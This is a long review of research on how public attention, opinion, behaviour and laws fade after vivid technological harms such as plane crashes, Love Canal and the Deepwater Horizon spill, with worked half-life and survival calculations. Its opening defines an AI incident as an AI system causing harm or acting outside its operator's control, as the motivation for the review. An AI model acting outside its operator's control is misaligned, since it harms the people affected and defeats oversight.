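# How long public and policy responses last after a vivid technological harm

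## What it means for a response to fade, and how to measure it

After a plane crash, a disease outbreak, a chemical explosion or a large theft of personal data, people pay attention, change some of their habits and ask for new rules. Much of this later fades. Researchers in political science, economics, psychology and public health have measured how fast, usually for one kind of change at a time. Their results are relevant to how long public concern and regulation would last if an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused a vivid harm and a government responded with a regulation.

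A salient incident is a harmful event vivid enough to draw wide news coverage. A response is any change the incident causes. An AI incident is a publicly known event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its operator's control.

### Four kinds of response

Attention is the time people spend reading about an incident and the space news outlets give it. Analysts measure it with page views and story counts. Opinion is what people tell survey interviewers, such as that they fear nuclear power or want stricter rules for banks. Private behaviour covers purchases, travel and the steps people take to protect themselves, such as getting a vaccine or changing a password. Law covers official rules, from statutes to voluntary government guidance.

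Attention, beliefs, behavior and rules can fade at different rates. Someone may stop reading about a crash within a week and take four flights over the next year, yet still tell an interviewer at the end of that year that flying is dangerous. A safety rule written after the same crash stays in force until it expires or officials withdraw it, whether or not anybody still thinks about the crash. A single figure for how long the reaction lasted would hide these differences.

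*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) similarly separates the possible effects of one event, including lasting attitudes, lost business sales, political pressure and changes in regulation. It also warns against inferring the size of these effects from the physical damage. For example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in the United States was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, but it brought stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. Death tolls are therefore a poor substitute for measuring each response directly.

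### Baseline and half-life

Every such measurement starts from a baseline, the level a measure would have had without the incident, which usually differs from the level just before it. Suppose an airline carries 100,000 passengers a month and has been growing by 6% a year. One of its planes crashes, bookings drop, and a year later the airline is back to 100,000. Without the crash it would probably have carried about 106,000, so it is still some 6,000 short, even though a before-and-after comparison would suggest a full recovery.

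Analysts have to estimate the baseline after the incident because they cannot observe it. They can extend the earlier trend. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, call this extended line the "counterfactual" and measure the effect as the gap between it and what happened. Analysts can also use a comparison group that the incident did not affect, such as a similar airline in another country. The two methods work best together, because a trend can change for reasons unrelated to the incident, and a comparison group can reveal such a change.

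The half-life of a response is the time it takes to fall to half its size above or below the baseline. The term comes from the physics of radioactive decay, and it fits most neatly when a response shrinks by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. This is exponential decline, and its formula is:

R(t) = R(0) × (1/2)^(t/h)

Here R(0) is the size of the response at the start, usually its peak, R(t) is its size after a time t, and h is the half-life. Suppose a contamination scare pushes sales of a food to 60% below baseline, and the gap has a half-life of 4 weeks. After 12 weeks, or three half-lives, the gap has halved three times, from 60% to 30% to 15% to 7.5%.

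Researchers can also calculate the half-life from two measurements of the gap. If a gap of 60 points shrinks to 15 points in eight weeks, it has halved twice, so the half-life is four weeks. This only works if measurements are frequent enough. Monthly sales figures cannot reveal a half-life of four days, and an annual survey can miss a change of opinion that comes and goes between rounds. A study may therefore find no response because its measurements were too far apart.

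### Long tails and power laws

Many responses never fade completely. Some customers never come back, and some people keep a habit they took up in a frightening week. The long tail is the small part of a response that fades much more slowly than the rest, or does not fade. In the food example, suppose that 10 of the 60 points are permanent and the other 50 halve every four weeks. By week 12, those 50 points have shrunk to 6.25. With the permanent 10 added, sales are 16.25% below baseline, more than twice the gap in the simple case.

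| Weeks after the peak | Gap if all 60 points fade | Gap if 10 points never recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 30 | 35 |
| 8 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 16.25 |
| 52 | less than 0.01 | 10 |

When part of a response persists, a single half-life no longer describes the whole curve. The gap in the right-hand column takes about 5.3 weeks to halve to 30 points and another 8 weeks to halve again, but it never halves a third time, to 7.5. A response reported to have "a half-life of five weeks" can therefore still have a sizeable permanent effect, so readers need to know both the half-life and the size of that effect.

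A flat stretch at the end of a curve can also be the baseline. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (West, Leskovec and Potts, 2021) describes mentions of people after their deaths as a fast-fading part plus a constant. On average, the constant was close to the level of mentions before death, so it was mostly baseline. Only data from before the event can show whether a flat stretch is a lasting response or the baseline.

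Another shape in this literature is the power law. Under exponential decline, a response loses the same share of itself every week, while under a power law that share shrinks over time. In a simple version, the response halves each time the elapsed time doubles, so it loses half its size between day 1 and day 2 but only about 3% between day 30 and day 31. *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels* (Radvansky, Parra and Doolen, 2024), a survey of experiments on forgetting, describes the same pattern in logarithmic time, where each doubling counts as one equal step and a power law removes a constant proportion per step. Some papers combine the two shapes, as *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) does for visits to Wikipedia pages.

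A power-law curve for a whole population does not prove that any one person forgets that way. If half of an audience loses interest with a half-life of one week and the other half with a half-life of ten weeks, total interest falls by 28% in the first week. By week 10 the first group's interest has almost gone, and the weekly loss is only about 7%. Interest declines exponentially in each group, but the decline in the total slows over time, as it does in a power law. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a paper on memory in the sense of balance, describes this effect of averaging. The difference could matter for policy because a few very committed people may have a different political effect from faint interest across the whole public.

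### Survival rates and censored cases

A law usually stays fully in force until it ends, so the natural way to measure fading is across many laws. The survival rate is the share of laws or rules still in force a given number of years after adoption. The yearly repeal risk is the chance that a law in force at the start of a year will end that year. The method comes from medicine, where it is used to track how long patients live. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes its use on American statutes.

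If the yearly risk stays constant, survival follows the same exponential formula as the food sales. With a risk of 2% a year, about 82% of laws are still in force after 10 years and 55% after 30, and the half-life is roughly 34 years. The risk can also change over time. If it is 5% in each of the first five years, while opponents are still fighting the law, and 1% a year after that, 74% of laws survive 10 years and 60% survive 30. Fewer of these laws than of the first group survive 10 years, but more survive 30, so a survival rate means little without the number of years.

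Many laws are also still in force, which makes them censored cases, meaning that their end has not been observed. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) points out that a censored time understates the true one, so a law that has lasted five years so far may last fifty.

Leaving out responses that are still in place gives wrong answers, and so does treating them as finished. In a hypothetical set of ten laws, five are 20 years old and five are 5 years old. Legislators repealed one of the newer laws in its fourth year and two of the older ones in their 12th and 15th years. The three repealed laws lasted about 10 years on average, but that figure leaves out the seven laws still in force. The share still in force, 70%, overstates the 20-year survival rate because four of the seven remaining laws are only five years old.

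The standard solution, the Kaplan-Meier method, counts each law for as long as it has a record. In year 4 all ten laws are under observation and one ends, so 90% survive. The four remaining newer laws leave the count after year 5. In year 12 one of the five older laws ends, which brings survival to 90% × 4/5, or 72%. In year 15 one of the remaining four ends, and survival falls to 72% × 3/4, or 54%. The method assumes that the newer laws face the same risks at each age as the older ones did. If legislatures have become quicker to repeal, 54% is too high.

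Survival rates also don't measure erosion, the weakening of a rule after adoption through delay, waivers, lack of funds or weak enforcement. A rule that no inspector enforces still counts as fully surviving. A survival rate is therefore better read as an upper limit on how much of the original legal response remains.

### Three errors to watch for

A common error in work on incidents and law is to study only the incidents that led to laws. Suppose that 50 explosions draw wide news coverage in a country over several decades and that five of them lead to a law. A historian who studies only those five will find a vivid explosion before every law, even though only one in ten vivid explosions led to one. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) explains that cases with the same outcome show what they have in common, but not whether those features are just as common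 where the outcome never happened. Scholars had noticed that governments in a handful of fast-growing countries kept labour unions weak, and had concluded that weak unions help growth. When Geddes added slow-growing countries, the relationship disappeared.

A second distortion arises because people tend to remember the incidents whose effects lasted. A sample of well-known cases will therefore overstate persistence, even if the person who chose them never looked at how long the effects lasted. The problem is widespread. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, note that earlier research on disasters and policy relied mainly on single cases or small sets of them.

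An analyst can also mistake a trend or a season for an effect and find a response where there was none. Suppose a ferry accident happens at the end of August on a route popular with tourists. Passenger numbers fall in September, as they do every year, and rise again in spring. An analyst who compares the following months with August will find a large response with a half-life of some months, when the whole pattern may be seasonal. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years removes most of this error, but not the effects of other events that happen at the same time, such as a recession or a rise in fares. For these, Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest a comparison group that the event could not have affected, which can be hard to find. If frightened passengers move from ferries to trains, train travel is a bad comparison, because the accident increases it and makes the fall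 in ferry travel look larger than it was.

Changes in record-keeping cause a similar problem. After an incident, governments often require more reports of the same kind of harm, so the number of reported cases rises even if the harm itself does not.

The last error is to stop measuring too early. In the food example, an analyst might have figures only for the peak, when the gap was 60 points, and for week 12, when it was 16.25. Assuming a plain exponential, the analyst would calculate a half-life of 6.4 weeks and forecast a gap of about 0.2 points at week 52, when the true gap is 10. Two measurements cannot distinguish a slow decline to zero from a fast decline that leaves a permanent gap. That requires data from well after the fast decline has ended.

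Ending a study too early can also make a temporary change look permanent. Geddes describes a study of inflation in Chile by the economist Albert Hirschman that ended in 1961, after two years in which the rate fell from 33% to 5% and 10%. Hirschman expected competing groups to learn that driving up prices was futile, but figures up to 1972 showed no sign of such learning. Research on laws faces the same risk over decades. Nearly all rules made in response to AI incidents are too new to have a ten-year survival rate, so any forecast for them has to use long-run figures from older technologies.

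## Theories of why responses fade and why some laws outlast them

Long-run figures from older technologies help forecast how long a new rule will last only if similar causes are at work in both cases. Psychologists and economists have proposed reasons why the public loses interest in a danger. Political scientists have studied why legislatures act in the short time before interest fades, and they disagree about what happens to the laws afterwards.

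### Why interest and fear fade

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in the way Americans respond to domestic problems. It has five stages, which almost always come in the same order:

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public takes little notice. Conditions are usually far worse now than they will be once people become interested.
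2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after a dramatic event. The public is frightened and also confident that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People then realise what a solution would cost. It needs money and sacrifices from large groups, because the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions. Drivers, for instance, cause smog but want to keep their cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some push the subject out of their minds because it threatens them, and others are bored. Meanwhile a newer issue has usually reached the second stage.
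5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals. The institutions and programmes that governments set up at the height of concern "almost always persist".

Downs thought that problems that go through the cycle generally have three features: only a minority suffers badly from the problem (usually less than 15% of the population), the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. Air crashes fit well. Few people are ever in one, most passengers like cheap flights, and television soon stops showing the wreckage. A recession, which hurts most households, should hold attention for longer.

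Downs's cycle predicts the order of the stages but not their length, which he allowed to vary. He expected problems that had been through the cycle to keep getting more attention, on average, than those the public had never discovered.

Anthony Downs used pollution as his own example of the issue-attention cycle, and a review of a decade of polls in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, partly supports him. Pollution largely disappeared from people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment held up. The cycle may therefore describe how much people think about a problem better than it describes their views on it.

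In Downs's account, people lose interest partly because they learn what a solution costs. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described a psychological mechanism that doesn't require such learning. In *Availability*, they proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 people chose first place for most of the consonants.

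The availability heuristic would make a danger seem greater just after a vivid accident and smaller as the memory becomes harder to retrieve, even if the danger never changed. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a driver who passes an overturned car and for a while thinks an accident more likely, an experience they expected readers to recognise. Their ten experiments asked questions with countable answers, such as the number of words or combinations, and none followed a fear over time. The prediction that fear fades is therefore an inference from the heuristic, and has to be tested with surveys and observations of behaviour.

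Researchers could test the two accounts by checking whether interest falls faster when the remedy demands sacrifices from many people, as it should if Downs is right. If availability is the main cause, those sacrifices should matter little, and reminders such as a film or a second accident should raise fear again.

### How fear can outlast the evidence for it

Public alarm can reinforce itself instead of fading, as Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explained in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. After a salient event, people who know little about a risk take other people's alarm as evidence that the risk is serious. Others join in because they want approval or fear criticism, whatever they privately think. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger more prominent in public discussion, which makes it easier to recall and so more believable. Activists, companies and officials who understand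 this process can try to set it off on purpose.

Their main case is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. A chemical company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953, and a neighbourhood of over 200 houses later grew up there. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and the local press began to report residents' health fears. From 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions and protests and kept the story in the news. People who questioned the danger risked fierce criticism. The state's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at public expense. By 1980, 80% of Americans favoured prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided for $1.6 billion of spending over five years.

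In 1982 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported on 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater from the evacuated area and elsewhere, and found no contamination at Love Canal. The alarm continued anyway, and in a 1987 EPA study Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the clean-up programme.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that a cascade stops when nobody can gain by changing what they say in public. People who come to doubt the danger keep quiet because speaking up would make them unpopular and is unlikely to change the discussion. Younger people then grow up hearing only the accepted view. Because the consensus depends partly on silence, a small shock can expose the hidden doubts and quickly reverse opinion. Such a response would stay level for years and then drop suddenly, so a half-life could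 not describe it.

The article shows that this can happen but not how often. Kuran and Sunstein picked three examples of costly mistakes, which is the selection problem Geddes warned about. They also admitted in a footnote that they were relying on their readers' weakness for vivid examples.

### How an incident becomes a law

The EPA was already drafting the Superfund law when Love Canal made headlines, and the publicity got it passed. The political scientist John Kingdon built a theory on this kind of timing. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity* sets out his three "streams": problems that need attention, policy proposals, and politics. When conditions in all three are right, a policy window opens, a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption.

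Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, point out that attention can jump to a new problem while slower work goes on behind the scenes, and that policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are willing and able to solve the problem. Specialists may need years to work out a proposal, but the window for passing it may close within months, so a legislature that acts after an incident will tend to pass a proposal that already exists.

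If this is right, much of the text of an incident-driven law should be older than the incident, and an incident in a field with no ready proposal should lead to speeches and hearings but no law. According to a summary of Kingdon's book in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, a policy window can close because the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal wins out. A window also closes when the problem seems to have been fixed, so passing a law can itself end the interest that produced it.

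Some incidents change the policy agenda far more than others. Birkland's *After Disaster* examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", meaning sudden, harmful events that push a problem onto the agenda. His later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilize interest groups, some of which try to expand the issue while others try to contain it.

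Severity alone should therefore predict new law poorly. Two accidents with the same death toll could have very different results if campaigners were ready in one field but only the industry was organised in the other. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* likewise describes focusing events as working differently at different times and in different policy areas.

In many fields the law hardly changes for years, though it would change often if incidents regularly opened policy windows. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses this difficulty for Kingdon's framework. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered their theory of punctuated equilibrium as an explanation in 1993. They argued that a field stays stable under a "policy monopoly", a lasting arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions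 that decide it.

One theory holds that most incidents change almost nothing, while a few change a lot. Suppose that airlines, their regulator and one legislative committee treat crashes as a question for engineers, so most crashes lead to technical adjustments. Then, after one crash, reporters ask whether the airline had cut maintenance to save money. Other committees take up that question, outsiders get a hearing, and the rules change a great deal at once. The new arrangement can then last for decades, until the next major change.

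### What happens after a law passes

Kingdon's window explains why a law passes but not whether it keeps its force. The political scientist James Q. Wilson addressed that question by asking who pays for a policy and who benefits. Safety rules often have concentrated costs and spread-out benefits. A rule might cost five companies $20 million a year each and be worth $2 a year to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $200 million a year, twice what the companies pay. Yet each company could justify spending millions to weaken the rule, while hardly anybody would write a letter to protect a $2 benefit. After a vivid incident, public anger makes up for this lack of organised support. A few years later the anger has gone, but the companies still have the same costs. Rules should therefore erode more as attention fades, especially where a few firms bear the cost.

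In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik studied laws in a similar position, which Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes as reforms made on behalf of the general public, without powerful interest groups behind them and often with powerful interests against them. Patashnik examined taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing, and asked why some reforms lasted while others wore away. He concluded that lasting reforms destroy the "policy subsystem", the network of officials, legislators and interest groups that used to run the field, and change the politics around it. New groups form and make investments that depend on the reform. For example, a company that has bought emissions permits would lose money if the trading scheme ended, so it has a reason to defend the scheme.

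The same reasoning could apply to a safety rule. Once firms have paid for new equipment, they would not get that money back if the rule were repealed, and they may prefer that new competitors face the same expense. A rule that requires only paperwork or regular inspections involves no such investment, and firms save money every year that it is relaxed.

Some laws have defenders from the start because the people who benefit from them know it. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, their new public health insurance. A safety rule is less likely to create this kind of support, since nobody knows which passengers would have died in a crash that the rule prevented.

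Kamarck ran the Clinton administration's programme to reform government. Drawing on that experience in *Reinventing Reform*, she observed that reform is almost always unpopular in the short term because it disturbs existing power arrangements, and that its leaders have often left office before the good results arrive. This suggests that a law is most at risk in its first years. Patashnik made a similar point in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a policy institute: "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted".

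To repeal a federal statute in the United States, both houses of Congress must pass a new law, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. Kuran and Sunstein count the two chambers and the veto among the safeguards against laws made in a panic, but once such a law has passed, the same safeguards protect it from repeal. Opponents may find it easier to cut the law's budget, delay a deadline or win a waiver than to repeal it. An executive order has much less protection, since a later president can revoke it alone.

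### Where the theories conflict

Downs held that institutions outlast public attention. Wilson's and Patashnik's arguments imply that opponents can hollow out an institution while it still formally exists. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran President Johnson's "War on Poverty" and still existed in 1972 although poverty had faded as a central public issue. Historians now know how the agency ended, so its history can be used to compare these views.

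*A Mission Without Precedent* (LaRochelle, 2023) follows the Office of Economic Opportunity from its creation in 1964. In 1966 its director asked for $3.5 billion. Congress provided $1.6 billion and reserved money for specific programmes, which left the agency less freedom to choose its own. Richard Nixon tried and failed to abolish it in 1973, and in 1974 it became the Community Services Administration. Ronald Reagan closed it on 30 September 1981, 17 years after its creation and nine years after Downs's article.

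Downs was right that the agency could survive a loss of public interest, and it also survived a hostile president. But its opponents had cut its money and powers long before they closed it. LaRochelle attributes the different outcomes under Nixon and Reagan largely to skill. Nixon's attempt to close the agency was haphazard and openly political, while Reagan gave the job to an experienced administrator, Dwight Ink. If so, how long an institution lasts depends partly on how competent its opponents are, which is hard to forecast.

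The case covers only one agency, an anti-poverty programme. Opposition grew partly because the public had stopped paying attention, but renewed attention can hurt an institution as well as help it. Opposition to this agency increased after the urban unrest of 1967, when many white Americans blamed government programmes for the violence.

Evidence from a larger number of federal bodies supports one part of Downs's account, that governments build institutions while the public is interested. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity peaks when public concern is greatest or immediately afterwards. This finding does not show how strong those institutions are ten years later.

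The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Downs was writing mainly about whether institutions exist, and he acknowledged that many anti-poverty programmes had far less money than they needed. To test the theories against each other, researchers would have to track budgets, inspections and waivers for years after attention had fallen. If Downs is right, these should settle above zero. Wilson's argument predicts continued decline, and Patashnik's predicts decline only where few people or firms have come to depend on the rule.

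Kuran and Sunstein attribute Superfund's long life to a public consensus that nobody dared to challenge. Patashnik's theory would instead explain it by the interests of the officials, contractors and towns that received the money. If the spending continued after public fear of waste sites fell, his explanation would be the better one.

The table below compares the theories' predictions. Most entries for private behaviour are inferences, since the theories mainly concern public concern and politics.

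| Theory | Attention | Private behaviour | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle (Downs) | Rises fast, declines gradually, stays above its old level | Little change where it requires sacrifice | Institutions persist and keep some effect |
| Availability heuristic (Tversky and Kahneman) | Fades with memory, returns with reminders | Precautions rise and fall with perceived risk | Demand for rules peaks soon after the incident |
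| Availability cascade (Kuran and Sunstein) | Can stay high for years, then drop suddenly | People follow the accepted view despite private doubts | Lasts at least as long as the public consensus |
| Policy window and focusing event (Kingdon, Birkland) | Short burst | No clear prediction | Passes soon after the incident if a proposal is ready |
| Punctuated equilibrium (Baumgartner and Jones) | Long quiet periods, rare bursts | No clear prediction | Rare large changes, then long stability |
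| Concentrated costs (Wilson) | Public loses interest, regulated firms do not | Firms resist or avoid the rule | Erodes as attention fades |
| Dependent groups and investments (Patashnik) | Matters less once new groups defend the law | Firms and people invest around the rule | Lasts where they invest, erodes where they do not |

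## What web traffic and news counts show about attention

Downs expected public interest in a problem to rise fast, decline gradually and settle above its old level. Daily web traffic lets researchers check this and measure how fast interest rises and falls. Wikipedia publishes view counts for each of its articles. Plane crashes are convenient to study because each has an exact date and no article about it exists beforehand, so the baseline is zero and every view is part of the response.

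### Plane crashes on Wikipedia

García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, collected 1,496 English and 488 Spanish Wikipedia articles on aircraft accidents and incidents. To measure how attention falls, they used only the crashes that had an article within three days, 206 in English and 80 in Spanish, and followed daily views for 50 days after the peak. They plotted the views on a logarithmic scale, where exponential decline is a straight line, and fitted three connected straight lines. The first line, which covers the steep fall after the news breaks, ended about 3 to 10 days after the peak in both languages.

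The number of deaths did not correlate significantly with the length or steepness of this first phase. More deaths raised the peak, but in English only above about 40. A deadlier crash therefore keeps readers longer mainly because its article starts with more views. If views halve every day and a half, an article with ten times the peak takes only about five more days to fall to any given level.

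The article also gives a "half-life" for each crash, ranging from 0.3 to 24 days in English. García-Gavilanes and her co-authors calculated it as 1 divided by the slope of the first line, which gives the time views take to fall to 37% of their starting level if the fit uses natural logarithms, or to a tenth if it uses base 10. The true half-life is shorter, at 0.69 times the reported figure with natural logarithms or 0.30 times with base 10. The article's comparisons between regions use base 10. If the decay fits do too, a reported half-life of five days means that views halved in a day and a half.

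Igarashi and colleagues found almost the same speed using another method. They took English Wikipedia articles on five types of event from July 2015 to June 2020: earthquakes, deaths of notable people, aviation accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks. They followed each article for 300 days, stopping short of a year to avoid a rise in views at the first anniversary. They also dropped events whose articles never reached 1,000 views in a day or peaked five or more days late, which left 43 of 107 aviation accidents. The results therefore describe only events that people noticed.

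Their formula adds a fast exponential decline to a slow power law:

S(t) = C1 e^(−βt) + C2 t^(−α)

Here S(t) is the number of views t days after the peak, as a share of views at the peak. C1 and β set the size and decay rate of the fast part, and C2 and α set those of the slow part. For aviation accidents, the median β was 0.45 per day and the median α was 0.31. At those values, the fast part halves about every 1.5 days (0.693/0.45). The slow part is proportional to t^(−0.31), so it takes until about day 94 to fall to half its day-10 size, and on day 300 it is still at 35% of that size (30^(−0.31) ≈ 0.35).

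Igarashi and colleagues define a switching point as the first day on which the slow part is larger than the fast part. The median switching point was 10 days for aviation accidents and 10 or 11 days for every other type of event. The table uses these medians for an imaginary crash article whose fast part starts at 100,000 views a day. It is only an illustration, since a single crash may not have the median value for every quantity.

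| Days after the peak | Daily views from the fast part | Daily views from the slow part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63,800 | 2,300 |
| 3 | 25,900 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 30 | less than 1 | 790 |
| 100 | 0 | 540 |
| 300 | 0 | 390 |

The slow part keeps 35% of its day-10 size, but total views are already down to about 2% of the starting figure by day 10, and to 0.4% by day 300. About a third of all views in the 300 days still come after day 10, because there are so many of those days. That share is sensitive to the assumptions, and moving the switch to day 11 lowers it to about a quarter.

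Downs was right that interest stays above its old level, but the first decline takes only days and is hardly gradual. Legislatures usually need months to pass a law, so by the time a bill on aviation safety comes to a vote, public interest in the crash is likely to be well under 1% of its peak, unless something has revived it. Whether the bill passes then depends mostly on people who were already organised around the subject, as Kingdon's and Wilson's accounts would suggest.

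Igarashi and colleagues interpret the two parts as two kinds of reader, one with temporary interest and one with lasting interest, but they assumed this division when they built the model.

### Other events and other media

The fast decline hardly varied between the five types of event, with a median β between 0.39 and 0.45. The slow decline varied more. By day 300, the slow part had shrunk to about 20% of its day-10 size for earthquakes and about 47% for the deaths of notable people. Many of those people had Wikipedia articles while they were alive, so some of the later traffic is probably baseline traffic to those articles.

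Okamura (2026), in *Logarithmic dispersion at marginal stability in collective attention*, took the 1,000 most-viewed English articles of each day between July 2015 and the end of 2020 and followed each for a year, producing more than two million series. After the first day, typical views fell by about 14% with each doubling of the elapsed time in the 2015 group and by about 17% in the 2020 group. This decline is much slower than the one after a crash. Two likely reasons are that the daily top 1,000 includes many articles with a steady readership and that the calculation leaves out the drop from the day of selection to the day after.

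Okamura also found that attention varied more between articles as they aged, so the average curve becomes a poorer guide to any single article. Attention seemed to fade faster in the later groups, but the change was uneven from year to year, and Okamura does not think six years are enough to establish a trend.

News stories and tweets follow a similar pattern. West and colleagues counted mentions of 2,362 public figures in English-language news and on Twitter in the year before and the year after their deaths. A public figure's death differs from a plane crash, but it is sudden and has a known date, and the year before it provides a baseline. Mentions above their constant level declined as a power law, with an exponent of 1.34 in the news and 1.54 on Twitter. Each doubling of the time since death therefore cut the remaining extra mentions by about 60% in the news and 66% on Twitter.

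The extra mentions fell below the constant level after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. Twitter took longer, despite its steeper decline, because its spike was bigger. The median person's mentions peaked at about 280 times the usual level on Twitter and about 95 times in the news. From day 30 onwards, the median person's mentions were back at the old level in the news and 3.8% above it on Twitter. But 7% of the people in the news and 11% of those on Twitter were in a group with a very large long-term rise.

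Tweets about hurricanes fade faster still. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (Arnold, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2020) counted hashtags with storms' names in a sample of roughly a tenth of all tweets from 2009 to 2019. For a typical storm, 90% of the year's attention was over in one to four days. If attention fell exponentially, its half-life was about a day or less, because an exponential response is 90% over after 3.3 half-lives. For Hurricane Harvey, which destroyed tens of billions of dollars' worth of property in 2017, 90% of the attention was over in 15 days.

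Search data show interest lasting a roughly similar time. The news site Axios and the design firm Schema studied the biggest news of 2018 using Google Trends, Google's index of how often people search for a term. According to Essner's summary for the Public Relations Society of America, events held the public's interest for seven days on average. Interest in the American midterm elections lasted longest, at 43 days. Searches for sudden events, such as the sinking of a tourist boat in Missouri, rose sharply and then fell slowly.

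Some figures for online news are shorter because they don't measure how long attention to an incident lasts. *Half-life of Youtube News Videos* (2025) defines a video's half-life as the time it takes to collect half of its first 24 hours of views, and reports country averages of 4 to 15 hours. This half-life can't exceed a day, and it covers only one video, while an incident leads to many.

The two-part decline also appears over much longer periods. Igarashi and colleagues cite a study of citations to scientific papers and patents and of online attention to songs, films and biographies, which found a fast exponential decline followed, after years, by a slower one. They point out that these yearly curves do not apply to day-to-day changes, which matter most for an incident.

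### Reminders and repetition

After a plane crash, people read more about earlier crashes. In *Memory Remains*, García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and colleagues (2016) compared views of older crash articles in the week after a new crash with their average over the previous year. In March 2015, a co-pilot deliberately flew Germanwings Flight 9525 into a mountain in the Alps. For several days afterwards, more people than usual read about American Airlines Flight 587, which had crashed in New York in November 2001, although neither article linked to the other.

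Wikipedia articles on the nine most-viewed new crashes drew 6.3 million views in their first weeks, and articles on older crashes gained an estimated 9.8 million extra views, 1.56 times as many. Excluding pairs of articles with a link between them lowered the ratio to about 1.03, so links explain only part of the effect. Among the older crashes, the more recent ones gained more views, and the effect faded out for crashes more than about 45 years old. García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and their co-authors suggest that by then the adults who remembered a crash may have died or forgotten it, or may not use Wikipedia.

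This result fits the availability heuristic, though page views cannot show whether fear returned too. It also makes it harder to measure how long attention to a crash lasts, since some readers who open an article about it on day 200 come because of a later crash. Without the later crash, attention to the first would probably have faded faster.

Repeated incidents of the same kind can attract less attention each time. *Public Information Demand During the 2026 Bundibugyo Virus Outbreak* compares Google searches across six outbreaks of Ebola disease, using an index that sets the highest peak, from the West African epidemic of 2014, at 100. Searches peaked at 5 during the 2018 to 2020 outbreak in Kivu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed 2,299 people. They hardly registered on the index during outbreaks in Uganda in 2022 and in Congo's Kasaï region in 2025, and reached 6 during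 the 2026 outbreak, which involved a less familiar species of the virus.

The paper offers declining novelty as one explanation, along with differences in severity, internet access and competing news. Six outbreaks are too few to separate these causes. The 2014 epidemic was also the largest in history, so some later decline was to be expected.

### The Gulf oil spill

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and a well owned by the oil company BP began to leak. According to *100 Days of Gushing Oil*, a report by the US-based Pew Research Center, the spill took up 22% of news space and airtime over the next 100 days, almost twice as much as the economy. It was the top story in nine of the 14 full weeks and among the top three in all 14.

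Pew contrasted this with other disasters since 2007, most of which it called "one week wonders". The table gives the share of news coverage in the peak week and in a later week. The half-lives assume exponential decline and are rough because the data are weekly.

| Event | Peak week | Later week | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech shooting, 2007 | 51% | 7% one week later | 2.4 days |
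| Minneapolis bridge collapse, 2007 | 25% | about 6% one week later | 3.5 days |
| West Virginia mine accident, 2010 | 17% | 3% one week later | 2.8 days |
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | 41% | 3% in week six | 9 days |

News coverage of the BP oil spill took weeks to peak. The spill's share of coverage was 5% in the week of the explosion and stayed at or below 20% until late May. It was 44% in the week of 14–20 June (Pew Research Center, *Oil Leads Again as Stocks, Spies and Politics Contend for Coverage*, 2010), then fell to 23% and 15% in the next two weeks (Next TV, *Oil Spill Coverage Trending Down*). It rose again to 20% in mid-July, when BP fitted a new cap (Pew Research Center, *PEJ News Coverage Index*, 2010).

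In the first week of August, when BP sealed the well by pumping heavy mud into it, the spill made up 11% of news coverage, according to Pew Research Center's *A Tough Economy and a Plugged Leak Top the News* (2010). Pew's *The 2010 Midterms Rise; the Gulf Spill Sinks* (2010) reported that a week later the spill's share had fallen to 3%, the lowest since the explosion. That drop implies a half-life of under four days, about the same as for the bridge collapse.

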